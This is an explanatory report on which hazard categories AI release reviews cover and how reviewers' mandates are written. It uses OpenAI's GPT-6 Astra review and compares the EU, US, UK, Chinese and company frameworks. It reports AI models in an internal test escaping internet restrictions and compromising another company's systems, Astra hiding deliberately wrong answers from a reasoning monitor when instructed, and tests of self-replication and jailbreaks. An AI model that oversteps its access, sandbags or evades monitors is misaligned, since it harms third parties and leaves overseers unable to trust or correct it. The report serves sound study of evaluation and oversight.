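# Which hazard categories AI release reviews should cover and how reviewers' mandates should be written

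## What does a release review do, and what does its mandate settle?

A release review examines an AI model before it becomes available to others, to help decide whether and how the developer releases it. Reviewers give the model questions and tasks to test, for example, whether it could help someone break into a computer network or grow a dangerous virus, or whether it follows the instructions of the people running it. A hazard category is a named kind of danger that a review tests for. The reviewer's mandate is the text that sets out what the reviewer must, may and may not examine, and what follows from the findings. It can be a law, a government order, a contract or a company policy. Often it is a contract or a policy, because developers take part in many outside assessments that no law requires, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier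 AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

The practice is only a few years old. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has been building its testing team since November 2023. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff described a test as a snapshot and thought the science too immature to certify any model as safe. That is still roughly the case. Huo (2026), in the American radio piece *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found open questions about the science and the field's independence. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes little consensus on protocols, the scope of outside assessments, or how to use the results.

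### One review from start to finish

OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document OpenAI released with the model, gives readers enough detail to follow most of the review.

OpenAI's review of Astra began while it was still an internal model. Staff concluded that it might reach the company's top level of hacking ability, and they tightened security around its saved versions, or checkpoints. OpenAI's own testers already had the model, and the company then gave pre-release access to outside groups, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security lab. SecureBio received an ordinary checkpoint, a "helpful-only" version without the usual refusals on biology, and two configurations with the protections switched on.

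OpenAI's staff next chose the tests, a choice that depends on a theory of how harm would happen. Under its Preparedness Framework, a company policy, OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. For biology, the staff assume that novices are held back mostly by a lack of laboratory skill, especially the hands-on knowledge that nobody writes down. So they ran four tests of whether Astra could troubleshoot experiments. If they had assumed that the main obstacle was buying the ingredients, they would have needed different tests.

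Reviewers then compare the results with thresholds, the levels at which some stated consequence follows. OpenAI's framework describes these levels in words. A model is "High" in biology if it can give a novice meaningful help towards a known severe threat, and "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention. Each test also has a numerical "indicative threshold". On 322 virology questions the threshold was 31%, approximately what a virologist at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 55.78%. On 60 questions about tacit laboratory knowledge the threshold was 80% and Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused to answer many of the questions. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating the model, the score rose to 90%. Astra then passed the threshold on three of the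 four tests, one of them only because of this adjustment, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution.

The reviewers then examine the model's protections. SecureBio found that the safeguarded Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, compared with 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, compared with 99% for Sol. Four private firms looked for jailbreaks, meaning prompts that get a model past its protections, and found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. It is unclear how reassuring this is, since the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

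The review ends with a report and a decision. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal Safeguards Report, its Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership determined that the protections were sufficient for a public launch. SecureBio and Irregular supplied evidence but did not make the decision. The public card is a summary that leaves out details useful to attackers. OpenAI kept amending the card after the release, and on September 9 it added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

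### Who reviews, and what they can see

Developers do much of the testing themselves, Kumari observes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, and nobody sees more of the model than they do. OpenAI's testers could read Astra's private reasoning and the internal rules behind its safeguards, which outside users cannot see. But governments are better placed than developers to know who might attack whom. UK AISI's account of its own work notes that tracing a path from a model to a catastrophe often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. Developers also have an obvious interest in the result when they judge their own products.

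Government institutes bring that security knowledge, along with some independence from the developer's commercial interests. The American institute is a centre in the Commerce Department. It was called CAISI until autumn 2026, when it became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from its parent body, NIST. Developers often gave it models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

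Reviewers' weak points are funding and access to models. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has stopped publishing its research. The British institute has more money but still depends on developers for access. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, relayed reports that the institute would not get to test new models from either company. It did test how easily overseers could follow Astra's reasoning, but its time was limited and the tests did not include long tasks that the model carries out by itself. The institute therefore made no claim about whether overseers could monitor Astra overall.

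Outside evaluators are mostly small specialist organisations such as METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as dependent on company goodwill, and what they can find depends on the access they are given. Charnock and colleagues sort model access into three grades. With black-box access, an evaluator can only query the model and read its outputs, sometimes including its reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities behind each word. White-box access gives full access to the model, including the ability to retrain it. Evaluators also need time and background information. Apollo and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

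A newer arrangement puts evaluators inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) traces it to March 2026, when a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In November OpenAI announced four such assessors: METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may receive checkpoints, source code, training data and conversations with staff, according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Critics thought this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. One of them, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)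 that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages. Apollo's terms also let OpenAI withhold information for security or intellectual-property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff whom it has not approved in advance.

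### Capability, propensity and safeguard

Suppose a shop owner has an AI agent check the shop's website for security holes. Capability is whether the agent could break into the site if it tried its hardest. Propensity is what a model tends to do without being told to, for example whether the agent also breaks into the payment company's servers after being told to stay on the shop's site. If a thief asks the same agent to rob the shop, it should refuse. That refusal is a safeguard, as is a monitor that cuts the session off or a rule that gives only verified security professionals access to the hacking functions.

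Capability, safeguards and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, testers want refusals out of the way, so they use helpful-only versions of the model. To test safeguards, they need the refusals back on. To measure propensity, they have to give the model ordinary work and watch what it does. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. On this evidence, Astra was less inclined to overstep even though it was considerably better at hacking, and testers could not have inferred either result from the other.

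Overstepping has already happened outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI models in an internal test got around their restrictions on internet access and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. No one had stolen the models, and a review that examined only what they would do for malicious users would have missed this risk.

Propensity can also undermine a capability test, since a score means little if the model was not trying. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to hide this. A monitor reading the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Because Astra was told to underperform, the experiment is not evidence that it does so without instruction, but OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect this if it happened.

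### The five things a mandate settles

Every mandate has to specify which models are reviewed, which dangers the reviewer examines and how deeply, who judges the results and by what standard, and what happens after that judgment. If the mandate omits one of these, someone decides it anyway, usually under time pressure.

The trigger is the condition that brings a model into review. UK AISI at first picked models likely to match or beat the best then available, using the computing power used to train them as a rough guide. Its staff admitted that this approach could miss other risky systems. A trigger can also send a released model back to review, for example when its developer connects it to new tools.

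Scope is the set of hazard categories, model versions and conditions of use that the review examines. The model version matters because a reviewer who tests only the finished product will see it refuse some requests that the helpful-only model would answer.

The depth of a review depends largely on time and access. UK AISI has outlined three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. A standard review with manual work takes one to two weeks of testing. The most intensive tier can take several weeks and may include uplift studies, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it with existing tools such as internet search. A worrying result at one tier triggers the next. The institute's staff called it an open question how often the quick tests would miss something the slow ones would catch.

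Somebody then has to judge the evidence, which is rarely consistent. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber depends on attacks against "hardened" systems, which have strong defences. Irregular saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into the official release of a web browser and a hardened operating-system kernel, and OpenAI judged that the model had reached Critical. Someone with only Irregular's results might have decided otherwise. For some of the newer biology tests, OpenAI said that setting any threshold was difficult, and it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

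A release review's consequences range from nothing to refusal of release. OpenAI initially restricted advanced cybersecurity work with Astra to a group of testers. NIST describes the American government's agreements with developers as supporting "voluntary product improvements", a much weaker consequence. Charnock and colleagues write that an embedded evaluator's serious finding might go to a senior employee, the board, a government body, or no one in particular.

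A mandate's trigger determines which models are reviewed, and its scope determines which dangers reviewers test for; these are separate choices. If the trigger is a quantity of training compute, a dangerous model trained with less is never reviewed. If the scope covers only cyberattacks, a model can pass every test and still be very good at teaching people about nerve agents. Trigger and scope are easiest to confuse when a test for one danger also serves as the trigger. This happens under US Executive Order 14409, whose voluntary framework tests hacking ability, as *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported. Adding more dangers to the scope does not help reviewers catch a model that the trigger misses.

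### The main hazard categories

Names and boundaries vary from one reviewer to another, but most lists draw on the following.

- Cyber: the danger that a model finds flaws in software and turns them into working attacks, whether for a person who asks or on its own initiative.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (CBRN): the danger that a model helps someone make or use one. What reviewers try to estimate is uplift, meaning how much the model improves a person's chance of doing harm compared with the tools they already have. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use. The same process can yield a good material or a bad one, as a researcher behind a new chemistry test explained in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.
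- Persuasion: the danger that a model manipulates what people believe or do, possibly on a very large scale. UK AISI has placed this under "societal impacts", a wider heading that also takes in criminal misuse and social destabilisation.
- Loss of control: the danger that an AI system acts against its operators' instructions in ways they cannot readily stop or reverse. UK AISI tests for abilities that this would require, such as a model copying itself to other machines. Success rates on those copying tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.
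- AI self-improvement: the danger that models speed up the building of more powerful models beyond what people can oversee. OpenAI had Astra hunt for 41 real bugs that had cost its researchers hours or days each. Astra scored 78.05%, which OpenAI still placed below its High threshold.
- Harm to users: the danger that a model encourages self-harm, eating disorders or emotional dependence, particularly in children. OpenAI tests for these too, but in a separate part of its review, outside the Preparedness Framework and its High and Critical levels.

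The categories overlap. An agent that hacks its way out of a test environment belongs under both cyber and loss of control. OpenAI's cyber threat model for Astra covers attacks the model starts by itself as well as those a criminal requests. Another reviewer could classify the same behaviour differently, so two lists that both include "cyber" may not cover the same hazards.

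## Which dangers do today's reviews check?

Most Western release reviews cover hacking and chemical and biological weapons. Beyond these, the lists of hazards differ widely, mainly because they were written for different purposes. European officials needed categories that fit a legal definition, the American centre works on national security, and China's rules began as a way to control what chatbots tell the public.

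The European list is in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a July 2025 Code of Practice that developers can voluntarily follow to meet binding duties under the EU AI Act. OpenAI has two lists, the Preparedness Framework, which it used for Astra, and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet European and Californian law. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework category by category. The American centre's announcement of its agreements with developers names no hazards, but Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* describes the centre's core work as testing for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks.

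In the table below, "required" means anyone working under the text must assess the danger. "Optional" means the text attaches a condition, calls only for research, or leaves the choice to the reviewer. "Absent" means the danger is not on the published list. These labels don't show how binding a text is, which differs between a law that a state can enforce and a policy that a company can rewrite.

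| List and date | Cyber | Chemical and biological | Radiological and nuclear | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Persuasion | Rights and everyday harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, Code of Practice, July 2025 | Required | Required | Required | Required | Optional: a possible source of other risks | Required | Optional: only if systemic |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | Required, for attacks without human oversight | Required | Required | Required | Absent | Absent | Absent |
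| US centre's agreements, May 2026, as described by Tom's Hardware | Optional | Optional | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| UK AISI, its published work of 2024 and 2025 | Optional | Optional | Absent | Optional | Optional | Optional | Optional, in part |
| China's generative AI standard, in force since November 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Required |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025, as mapped by Coggins and colleagues | Required | Required | Optional: research only | Optional: research only | Required | Absent | Absent |
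| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, undated | Required | Required | Optional: research only | Required | Required, under loss of control | Optional: exploratory | Absent |

### The European list

Under the AI Act, a systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The Code names four such risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) harm, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each one, developers write scenarios, run model evaluations and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. They also have to define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other systemic risks, they can use different criteria if tiers do not suit them. The four named risks therefore get a more exacting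 review than those a developer identifies itself.

The definitions vary in breadth. CBRN covers accidents as well as attacks, and loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, whatever the cause. Harmful manipulation covers only persuasion aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers, so it would not include a chatbot that talks one teenager into self-harm.

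The Code lists public mental health, privacy, discrimination and child sexual abuse material only as examples for developers to draw on when they look for further systemic risks. Many everyday harms would fail the legal test anyway, because they are not specific to the most capable models. For example, an old, weak model can reject job applicants because of their race as easily as a new one can. The experts who chaired the drafting had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be subject to these duties, and suggested that the Commission state clearly that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. Other EU laws still regulate privacy and discrimination.

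Automated AI research is not one of the four, but the Code lists the ability to automate AI research and development as a possible source of systemic risk, and "autonomously creating or improving AI models" as one way loss of control might come about. A developer following the Code could reasonably test for it only as a step towards loss of control. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework treats it as a separate danger, with its own High and Critical levels.

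### Catastrophic risk in American state law

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

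Each of these conditions excludes something. The cyber clause probably does not apply if a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, because a human is overseeing the model. A million separate frauds of $2,000 each would cost $2 billion, but they are not a single incident. A model that swings an election without committing any of the listed crimes is not covered. The law also does not prescribe particular tests, though it requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results when they release a new frontier model.

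The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set a higher threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought the act closer to California's law.

These thresholds matter because companies use different ones in their own policies. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines systemic risk to include contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. This is close to the Californian wording but leaves out serious injuries. The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety policy, sets a much higher threshold for "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A chemical attack that killed 200 people would count as a catastrophe under Californian law but not as severe harm under the Preparedness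 Framework.

OpenAI would not necessarily ignore such an attack, because a model that gives novices meaningful help with a known chemical weapon might well reach the High level, whatever the death toll in any one scenario. The bar still affects which dangers a company considers at all, and many dangers could kill dozens of people but never thousands.

### Government testing in the United States and Britain

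Most of the American centre's list reflects its focus on national security. When the Department of Commerce set up the centre as CAISI, it told staff to develop evaluation methods with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. In the same statement, the department told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Neither job gives the centre much reason to test whether a chatbot discriminates against tenants or makes children emotionally dependent.

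The centre also convenes a taskforce on the national-security risks of AI. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health among its members, and more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. The Energy Department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, and the centre's agreements allow classified testing, so the centre is better placed than any company to test for nuclear risks. There is no public record of whether it does, so "Absent" in the table means only that nobody has announced such tests.

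The renamed centre is still the industry's main government contact for testing. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes this as work on harnessing and securing "commercial SI systems", with guidelines for measuring and improving their security. Its chemistry testing has become a little more visible. FedScoop reported that in October 2026 Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI models, published DualChem, a benchmark it developed through a partnership with the centre to help government agencies judge a model's chemistry risks. But the centre has no permanent leader, according to ABC News, and its silence about its own research makes it hard for outsiders to check what it tests for. The voluntary framework under Executive Order 14409 is narrower still and covers only hacking.

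UK AISI has a wider list of dangers, although it has no regulation to enforce. Besides cyber, chemical and biological risks, it covers loss of control, persuasion and criminal misuse. In joint exercises with its American counterpart in 2024, it also tested how well models could develop software and AI. Because the institute chooses its own subjects, it can add or drop a danger without waiting for anyone to amend a law.

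### China's pre-release filing

Since August 2023, companies in China have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities if they offer generative AI services that can shape public opinion. The national standard for these services, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes calls to overthrow the state. The others are discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as stealing trade secrets, violations of other people's rights, and content too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medical advice.

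The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document that required providers to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering the 31 risks and test the model on a sample of them. At least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. This test measures what the model says to an ordinary user, but it would not show whether the model could plan a cyberattack if someone removed its refusals.

Chinese officials do discuss those dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Its second version, published in September 2025, covers nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, which makes it much closer to the European list. But the framework is guidance, and companies file their services based on the content tests. Chinese and European reviews would therefore look alike in a comparison based on the framework, but almost entirely different in one based on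 the standard.

### Company frameworks

OpenAI wrote both lists, so the differences between them are a good guide to how much a list's purpose affects its contents. OpenAI itself chose the three priorities of the Preparedness Framework. Loss of control and persuasion are in the Frontier Governance Framework because European law requires signatories to the Code to deal with them. Neither document covers discrimination, privacy or harm to individual users, although OpenAI tests for some of those elsewhere.

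OpenAI's framework fits the Code least well on manipulation. The Code requires model evaluations, an estimate of probability and severity, and measurable tiers for all four of its named risks. OpenAI makes such estimates for CBRN, cyber and loss of control, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory". It argues that companies can often deal with influence operations better by monitoring the model's use after release than by testing it beforehand. This is partly right, because an influence campaign can consist of thousands of messages that each look harmless, and a tester who sees one of them learns little. But monitoring starts after release, so it cannot inform the decision to release the model. The published framework also contains no tiers for manipulation, though it is a summary and the full version that goes to the EU's AI Office may have them.

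OpenAI's safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats, and its CBRN tiers include no nuclear or radiological capability above the lowest level. The company says that building a working nuclear weapon takes considerable, classified expertise, as well as fissile material and special equipment, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. If that is right, a company could list nuclear weapons as a hazard category and still be unable to test for them properly, and a mandate that requires an answer would have to assign the testing to a government.

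OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers, based on how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive. At the middle tier, a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitors that read its reasoning. Astra hid most of its deliberate mistakes from such a monitor when OpenAI told it to. That result comes from a single multiple-choice experiment, while the tier requires evading a variety of methods, but two reviewers could still disagree about where the model belongs. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory too, except for self-improvement.

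Other companies' lists are shorter or longer. Meta's first framework, from February 2025, covered only cyber and chemical and biological risks. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version set capability levels for CBRN, cyber, machine-learning research and harmful manipulation, and included an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and kept thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated research. Google DeepMind's level for manipulation was unusual, and it suggests that a developer can define one before release.

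### Counting what the lists and tests cover

Several groups of researchers have tried to measure coverage by counting how many risks from a long list a policy or set of tests addresses.

In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that developers use to report how good a model is, could supply the evidence that the EU Code requires. They studied six benchmarks with 194,955 questions in all. MMLU contributed 115,700 exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BBQ, a test of social bias, contributed 58,492. The researchers labelled 597 sampled questions by hand, noting which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. They then compared three language models' labels with the human ones and used the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label every question. Its agreement with the human labels, on a scale where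 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

They found 104,640 questions on hallucination, the tendency to make things up, and 56,249 on bias. Another 31 covered offensive cyber capabilities, 17 covered CBRN and five covered autonomy. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

The researchers grouped these results under the Code's four named risks. Harmful manipulation had 88.2% coverage, CBRN 1.7%, cyber 0.8% and loss of control 0.4%. The manipulation figure is misleading because it counts questions with two relevant labels twice and comes mostly from questions labelled as testing hallucination. MMLU alone supplied more than 80,000 of those, largely because the researchers treated wrong answers to factual questions as hallucinations, even though such errors aren't manipulation. Only 642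 questions, about 0.3% of the total, tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive, so manipulation is neglected too.

The zeros also need care, because the researchers left out coding tests and SecureBio's biology tests, even though their own survey showed that OpenAI and Anthropic used SecureBio's. They acknowledge that companies run more specialised evaluations, often in confidence. Astra's review, for example, used specialised tests of both virology and hacking. The study therefore shows that general benchmarks are no substitute for a dangerous-capability review, but not that nobody carries out such reviews.

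I would also trust the tiny numbers less than the large ones.

 

At the rates the study reports, the small hand-labelled sample probably contained no questions on cyberattacks or CBRN, so the check could not show how well Gemini recognised them. MMLU includes whole exams in virology and computer security, yet Gemini labelled only 16 of its questions as CBRN and 29 as cyber. A more lenient labeller might have found hundreds. The study's list of 13 capabilities also omits one that is in the final Code, the capability to cause serious and persistent infringements of fundamental rights.

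Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's Preparedness Framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts more than 1,600 risks from the research literature into 24 subdomains. They concluded that the framework does not prioritize evaluating 21 of those subdomains. They also graded how much pressure the policy puts on OpenAI to act, on a scale that rises from "allow" through "encourage" and "request" to "demand". They graded some evaluations as "request" but none as "demand", because the chief executive controls the resources and can approve a release against the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group.

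The figure of 21 depends heavily on how MIT divided the risks. Cyberattacks and weapons development share one subdomain, so two of OpenAI's three priorities fall in the same subdomain. Unfair discrimination, toxic content and unequal performance across groups each have their own. If MIT had split cyber, chemical and biological risks into three subdomains and merged the other three into one, OpenAI would have scored better with the same policy. The finding about demands is more robust, but it would apply to almost any voluntary policy, since a company can usually set aside rules it wrote for itself.

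The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* applies the same 24 subdomains to more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents, as they stood on March 23, 2026. In the pilot, described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Each document gets a score from 1 to 3 for each subdomain. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) says that good coverage requires clear and specific references and at least several sentences of description.

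The best-covered subdomains are security vulnerabilities in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, privacy, and lack of transparency. The subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons, on which release reviews concentrate, is not among these five. The least-covered subdomains are AI welfare, risks from several AI systems interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the centralisation of power, and environmental harm.

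These rankings describe what one collection of documents covers. Most of the documents are American, many are proposals that never became law, and the collection usually leaves out general laws that also apply to AI. For example, the map would omit an anti-discrimination statute that can protect people from a biased hiring model but doesn't mention AI. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that the language model tended to record coverage where a text merely used governance-related language, which may help explain why governance failure ranks so high.

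*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (Franklin, 2026) used a stricter rubric and found weaker coverage. It scored 21 prominent laws, policies and declarations on 29 kinds of risk. A document got 0 if it ignored a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it included some provisions against it and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average was 0.64, and economic and societal risks scored lowest. One person chose the documents and scored them. Narrow documents also lower the average by omitting risks outside their scope. For example, a biosecurity rule would score 0 on unemployment.

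The share of AI risks that a review covers depends on how finely those risks are categorized. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) uses a taxonomy drawn from 16 policies from nine companies and eight government frameworks in the EU, the United States and China. The taxonomy has four categories at its broadest level and 314 at its most detailed. The same review could cover all four broad categories but only a few dozen of the 314.

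The counts are most useful where studies with different methods find the same gap, as they do for dangers from AI systems working together. Prandi and colleagues found no benchmark questions on models colluding or coming into conflict with each other, and multi-agent risks are near the bottom of MIT's map. Coggins and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework allows these risks to be evaluated but does not require it. The EU Code lists collusion between models as a possible source of systemic risk, but not among the four dangers that every signatory has to assess.

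## How is it decided that a danger belongs on the list?

Some of the gaps in today's reviews are deliberate. OpenAI and the European Commission have each published criteria for deciding which dangers get their own category, and their lists differ. The Commission's list includes mass manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from its main safety policy in 2025. Neither list includes discrimination, although early drafts of the Commission's did.

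### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reserves its closest attention for what it calls Tracked Categories. To become one, a danger has to meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: someone can describe a chain of events by which a frontier model leads to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
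- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, people could not already cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with that little skill, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm as soon as it happens, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

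The danger that a model could coach a beginner through growing a known, deadly virus meets all five criteria. Biologists can explain how that might lead to mass deaths, and testers can get some idea of how close a model is by asking it questions about laboratory work. A beginner using a search engine in 2021 would probably have failed, and nobody can recall a virus once it spreads. The danger that a chatbot could slowly make millions of its users lonelier would probably fail the last criterion, and perhaps the third as well. The total harm might be very large, but it would build up over years, and the company could change the chatbot once it noticed.

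The 2021 baseline makes "net new" easier to meet than it sounds. OpenAI compares a model with the tools people had before frontier AI, not with rival models already on sale, so a danger stays on the list even if a competitor's model already poses it. However, if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, the framework lets OpenAI relax its own safeguards, provided that doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, that OpenAI announces the change, and that its safeguards remain stronger than the other developer's.

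Dangers that could contribute to severe harm but fail one of the criteria can become Research Categories. The five current ones are long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these and to share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but it doesn't promise to test for them before each release.

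Some Research Categories still have consequences. Under the framework's entry on long-range autonomy, a model that reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category needs a report on safeguards against misalignment, where the model itself causes the harm. Astra reached Critical in cyber, so it needed this report even though autonomy had no threshold.

The list has changed since OpenAI first published the framework in December 2023. That version tracked cyber, CBRN, persuasion and "model autonomy". In April 2025 OpenAI split autonomy into three parts and kept only self-improvement as a Tracked Category. It also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to the research list and removed persuasion from the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the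 criteria may change again.

### How the European Code recognises a systemic risk

The European Commission's Code of Practice starts from five broad types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. A developer lists the risks of these types that its model might pose, then analyses each one to decide whether it is systemic.

To count as systemic, a risk must meet the AI Act's three conditions on capability, market impact and spread, which the Code calls essential characteristics. The Code adds six "contributing" characteristics. A risk is more likely to be systemic if it grows with the model's capabilities, grows with the number of people the model reaches, can occur faster than anyone can respond, can set off other risks, is hard to reverse, or lets a few people cause disproportionate damage. The Code does not specify how many of these six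 a risk must have or how to weigh them.

Under the Code, a chatbot's potential to spread fake news would count for more if it had 500 million users than if it had 500. OpenAI's criteria don't take the number of users into account. OpenAI requires a severe harm to be immediate or beyond repair, while a slow, reversible harm could still qualify under the Code. The Code also sets no minimum for deaths or financial losses.

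Developers do not apply this analysis to the four dangers that the Code names, because its drafters already did so, "taking into account international approaches". This phrase, like OpenAI's borrowing ideas from Meta, is a reason to be careful about treating agreement between lists as independent evidence. If each new list draws on earlier ones, a danger can appear on all of them because one organisation chose it early.

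### When is a category worth testing?

Neither set of criteria says how to compare the value of testing a category with its cost, though the Code asks for scrutiny in proportion to the risk. A simple way to make the comparison is to say that a category is worth testing if

p × d × a × H > c

Here p is the chance that the model has the dangerous capability, and d is the chance that the test detects it if it does. H is the harm the capability would cause if the model were released untested, and a is the share of that harm the developer would prevent after a positive result. The cost of the test, including any delay to the release, is c.

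Suppose a capability would cause $10 billion of harm, and reviewers think there is a 2% chance that the model has it. Their test would detect it half the time, and the developer's response would avert 60% of the harm. The expected benefit of testing is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.6 × $10 billion, or $60 million. If the test costs $5 million, it is worth running, and it would be even at $50 million.

If the chance is only 0.01%, the benefit falls to $0.3 million and the test isn't worth its cost. The break-even point is about 0.17%, or one in 600. Reviewers don't have to agree on whether the chance is 1% or 5%, because the test is worth running either way. But they do need some reason to think it is higher than one in 600, which can be very hard to judge for a capability that no model has yet shown.

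OpenAI's criteria correspond roughly to the terms in the formula, with plausibility matching p, measurability d and severity H. The other two mostly affect a, because holding back a model averts little of the damage that criminals can already do with older tools, and testing before release adds less if a developer can easily repair the damage afterward.

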